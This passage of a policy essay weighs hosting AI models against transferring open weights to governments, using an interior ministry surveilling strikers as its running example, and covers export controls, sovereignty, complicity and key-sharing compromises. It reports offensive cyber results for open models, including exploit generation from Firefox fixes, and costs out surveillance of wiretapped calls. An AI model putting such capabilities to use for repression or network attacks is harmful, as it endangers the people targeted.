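| Recognising faces | Uses separate software, which camera companies already sell | Nothing |
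| Interpreting photographs | About seven months behind on Epoch AI's test with furniture assembly | Months |
| Attacking software with known flaws | Capable | Little |
| Finding new flaws and breaking into networks | Six to seven months behind | A lag that lasts as long as closed models keep improving |

Hacking is the clearest case for withholding weights. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 from July 2026. In one test, models had to build complete attacks on 41 known flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. Kimi K3 never gained full control over the code that runs, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models finished six or seven times in ten.

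Even so, a police hacking unit could use open weights to develop attacks on software. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, so even people who updated promptly were exposed.

Cutting off a hosted model delays the sorting of calls but does little else to prevent it. Suppose the ministry loses its hosted model and needs 90 days to buy a server and set up an open-weight one. The strike committee makes 54,000 calls in that time, and the ministry keeps the recordings. At 600 tokens a call, the transcripts total 32.4 million tokens, which one accelerator could process in 2.4 hours at 3,750 tokens a second. Transcribing the recordings would take a few more hours. A strike planned for the month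 after the cut-off would go ahead before the police had read about it, which could matter a great deal to the strikers. The police could still use the backlog to decide whom to arrest afterwards.

### Who releases the weights, and who might stop

Four Chinese companies, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, release most of the leading open-weight models, though Alibaba has kept some of its recent models closed. American companies including OpenAI, Google and Amazon also publish weights, as does Mistral in France.

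Chinese companies can offer governments much more than downloadable model weights. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, compares the spread of Chinese open-weight models with the earlier spread of Chinese telecoms equipment, which involved many of the same companies and countries. Subsidised equipment helped suppliers enter a market, and free weights now open the way for chips, cloud services and engineers. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that relying uncritically on Chinese models replaces one dependency with another.

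That warning applies to a ministry that buys the whole package, because it might then depend on a company like Huawei, which has shown no sign of objecting to surveillance. A ministry that downloads only the weights and runs them on its own server doesn't need anyone in China to keep using its copy.

Beijing may restrict new releases. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through an API. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as showing that Beijing could stop the flow of open models, not as a decision to do so. In August, Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) had argued that China's government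 wants both openness and control and had not settled the balance between them.

If the final rules stopped Chinese companies from publishing their best weights, foreign ministries could use those models only through Chinese APIs. Chinese companies would gain the powers that American hosts have. Geedge had similar powers over its firewall customers and used them to help Myanmar's junta block apps. Governments could also keep using the models they had already downloaded.

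In July, reports that the US government might restrict Chinese models started a debate in Washington over open weights. Microsoft (2026), NVIDIA, Meta and other technology companies published a joint letter supporting openness. OpenAI and Google signed within a day, but Anthropic and Amazon had not signed by the following week, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay defending open weights, reports that he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

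Supporters of limits argue that a ban could work because people would have to get a banned model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on an American cloud, and US law applies to both (Tech Policy Press, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). This seems plausible for a small criminal group, but much less so for a foreign ministry with its own server and access to Chinese download sites. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* objects that a ban on Chinese models would slow innovation and invite retaliation.

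The debate over withholding weights is mostly about cyber-attacks and biological weapons. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding how openly to release each model by assessing its risks, and Amodei's test is similar. A model that sorts and summarises phone calls would pass easily, because these standards don't treat that as a dangerous capability. So even strict limits would leave an interior ministry with plenty of models to use for surveillance.

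In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people to use AI where no one is monitoring it. His evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of American AI chips. He expects subsidised, monitored cloud services to keep more users where someone can audit them, but not those trying to evade oversight.

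Hosting protects people best from careless or opportunistic abuse. An official who adds a category for demonstrations to a working system may not have planned anything, and might drop the idea if the provider asked about it. A security service that set out to watch the opposition would run its own model from the start. Where courts and journalists are weak, hosting may be the only protection people have.

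### The case for owning the weights

Governments that want the weights worry that a foreign power could switch off something they need, and they rarely describe the choice as one between oversight and abuse. When Anthropic withdrew its two newest models worldwide in June 2026 on US orders, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, Woodward and Rogoyski report. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology sovereignty, calling the withdrawal "another wake-up call".

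Foreign spying is the other long-standing fear. Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance appeared in 2013. He recalls that President Obama tried to calm Americans by saying that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, and that this alarmed people in other countries. A foreign buyer could react the same way to the protections for "US persons" in OpenAI's contract with the Department of War.

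Some governments object to dependence itself. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A country that runs its courts, tax office and police on a hosted model lets a foreign company decide what those institutions may do with it, and its voters can't remove the company's managers. In February 2026, delegates from over 100 countries adopted a declaration that defined AI sovereignty as "complete independence" from foreign platforms, according to *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions.

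Supporters of this view can also argue that local control improves accountability, since a judge can get logs more easily from the ministry's server room than from abroad. As with disconnected clouds, that access protects strikers only where judges are independent.

Keeping everything at home also has practical drawbacks. According to CNAS, Iranian strikes took down two of the three Amazon data centres serving the United Arab Emirates. The country's rules on keeping data at home limited how much of the service could move abroad.

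Woodward and Rogoyski compare the position to satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. They conclude that countries will duplicate a technology controlled by one state, even a friendly one, because no promise to keep it running is fully credible. They think AI is a harder case because private companies also answer to shareholders and creditors.

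GPS is a good parallel for hosted AI on the risk of being cut off, but a weak one on abuse. GPS satellites only broadcast, so the United States never learned what a foreign police force did with the signal. Building Galileo protected Europe from an American cut-off without removing any outside check on its police, because GPS had never provided one. A ministry that replaces a hosted model with its own copy may give up such a check. Leaving a hosted model is also far cheaper than leaving GPS was, because one server is enough to sort an organised-crime unit's calls.

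The comparison also suggests that cutting off models for security reasons can make cut-offs less effective against repression, because each one will lead more governments to keep a backup. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to use two suppliers, preferably under different home governments, and to store open weights locally and test the switch regularly. A withdrawal would then "degrade capability rather than remove it". This is sensible advice for a hospital, but an interior ministry that followed it would also lose little if a provider withdrew its model over the ministry's wiretaps.

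### Hosting and complicity

Hosting raises a moral problem that transfer seems to avoid. When the ministry sorts a striker's calls on hosted machines, the provider's chips process them and the provider earns money from every transcript. If responsibility follows control, as the title of the essay on open weights states, a provider that keeps control shares the blame each day the abuse continues, while one that hands over the weights takes part only at the sale.

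A defender of hosting can answer that the provider's continuing role lets it stop the abuse and creates a duty to do so. Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, a company that contributes to abuse should end its contribution and use whatever influence it has over others involved. Hosting also gives victims someone to pursue. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties could complain about Microsoft to a European regulator because the recordings had been on servers in Europe.

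The argument that a provider hosting an AI system has a duty to prevent repression is persuasive only if the provider knows what its customer is doing. Liability gives the provider a reason to learn less, and confidential computing or a promise not to keep records gives it a respectable way to do so. A law could remove that excuse by requiring companies that host police systems to check how the police use them. Without such a law, the provider may have the duty but never learn enough to act on it.

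The objection doesn't really support transfer either. A provider that expects abuse and delivers the weights anyway has still helped, and can no longer withdraw that help. The objection is a reason to refuse the sale, even if the ministry would then download another model. Refusing might not protect any strikers, but the provider would have no part in what happened to them.

### Proposals between hosting and transfer

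One compromise is to keep police and intelligence agencies on hosted models and give other ministries the weights. The health ministry would gain independence from foreign pressure, and the provider would keep control over the interception unit's access. But these agencies all belong to the same government, so an official could carry the health ministry's copy to police headquarters on a portable drive. Sealed weights would make that harder, as long as the seal held. Police and intelligence agencies are also the most likely to insist on running everything themselves, because their work is secret.

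CNAS suggests offering closed American models to trusted markets and open-weight models to markets that demand them. This is backwards for preventing repression, because a government that wants no outsider to see what its police are doing would only have to demand the open-weight version.

Sellers could instead decide by the recipient's rights record, delivering weights only where independent judges oversee wiretaps and offering hosted access elsewhere. This rule would be easy to explain and would reward reform. But it shares two weaknesses with limits on sales of disconnected clouds. A country's courts can change while the installation stays, as Poland showed, and a government that failed the test could turn to a competitor. A country's overall record is also a poor guide to the conduct of one police unit, and the seller's home government would be tempted to make exceptions for its allies.

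Another possibility is to have outside auditors read a sample of what the police send to the model, so that neither the provider nor the ministry judges the ministry's conduct. The sample could be small. With the strike committee's phones added, the unit's model handles 40,600 calls a day, of which perhaps 120 mention the strike. The chance that a random sample of *n* calls includes none of them is (1 − 120/40,600)ⁿ, or about 5 per cent for 1,000 calls. At two minutes a transcript, reading 1,000 calls would take one auditor about 33 hours, or a week's work.

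Auditors can only check the system they are shown. Sorting the committee's 600 daily calls on a second machine would take one accelerator 96 seconds a day. Gomes proposes an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, along with chips that can report what they are running. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because enriching uranium takes a large plant. An inspector would be very unlikely to find a minute and a half of computing on an ordinary server, and older chips can't report what they are running.

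The most ambitious compromise is shared control of the off switch. The provider could deliver a sealed model that needs a new key every month, and divide each key among three parties so that any two can unlock it. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 does this with a straight line:

1. Let the secret key be 7, and draw the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, which crosses the vertical axis at 7.
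2. Give each party one point on the line: the provider gets (1, 10), the recipient government (2, 13) and an independent body (3, 16).
3. Any two parties can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7.
4. One party alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

The key that unlocks the model could be split among the provider, the recipient and an independent body, so that any two shares can rebuild it. If Washington ordered the provider to withhold its share, the recipient and the independent body could keep the model running. If the provider and the independent body both concluded that the police were using the model against strikers, they could withhold their shares, and the recipient could not run it alone. The shares would have to be combined inside the sealed machine, because otherwise the recipient could copy the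 key and run the model elsewhere.

No such arrangement seems to exist for AI models. The closest published idea is the guarantee of access that Woodward and Rogoyski want smaller states to negotiate. It would include published criteria for cutting off access and consultation beforehand, but only governments would be parties to it, including the one whose police might be abusing the model.

Shared control depends on an independent body that both sides trust. That body would be subject to the laws of its host country and would buy software and banking services from companies that a powerful state can threaten. The United States announced sanctions on the International Criminal Court in October 2026, even though the court has independent judges and more than a hundred member states. A body that held part of the key to a government's police systems could expect similar pressure from whichever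 side objected to its decisions.
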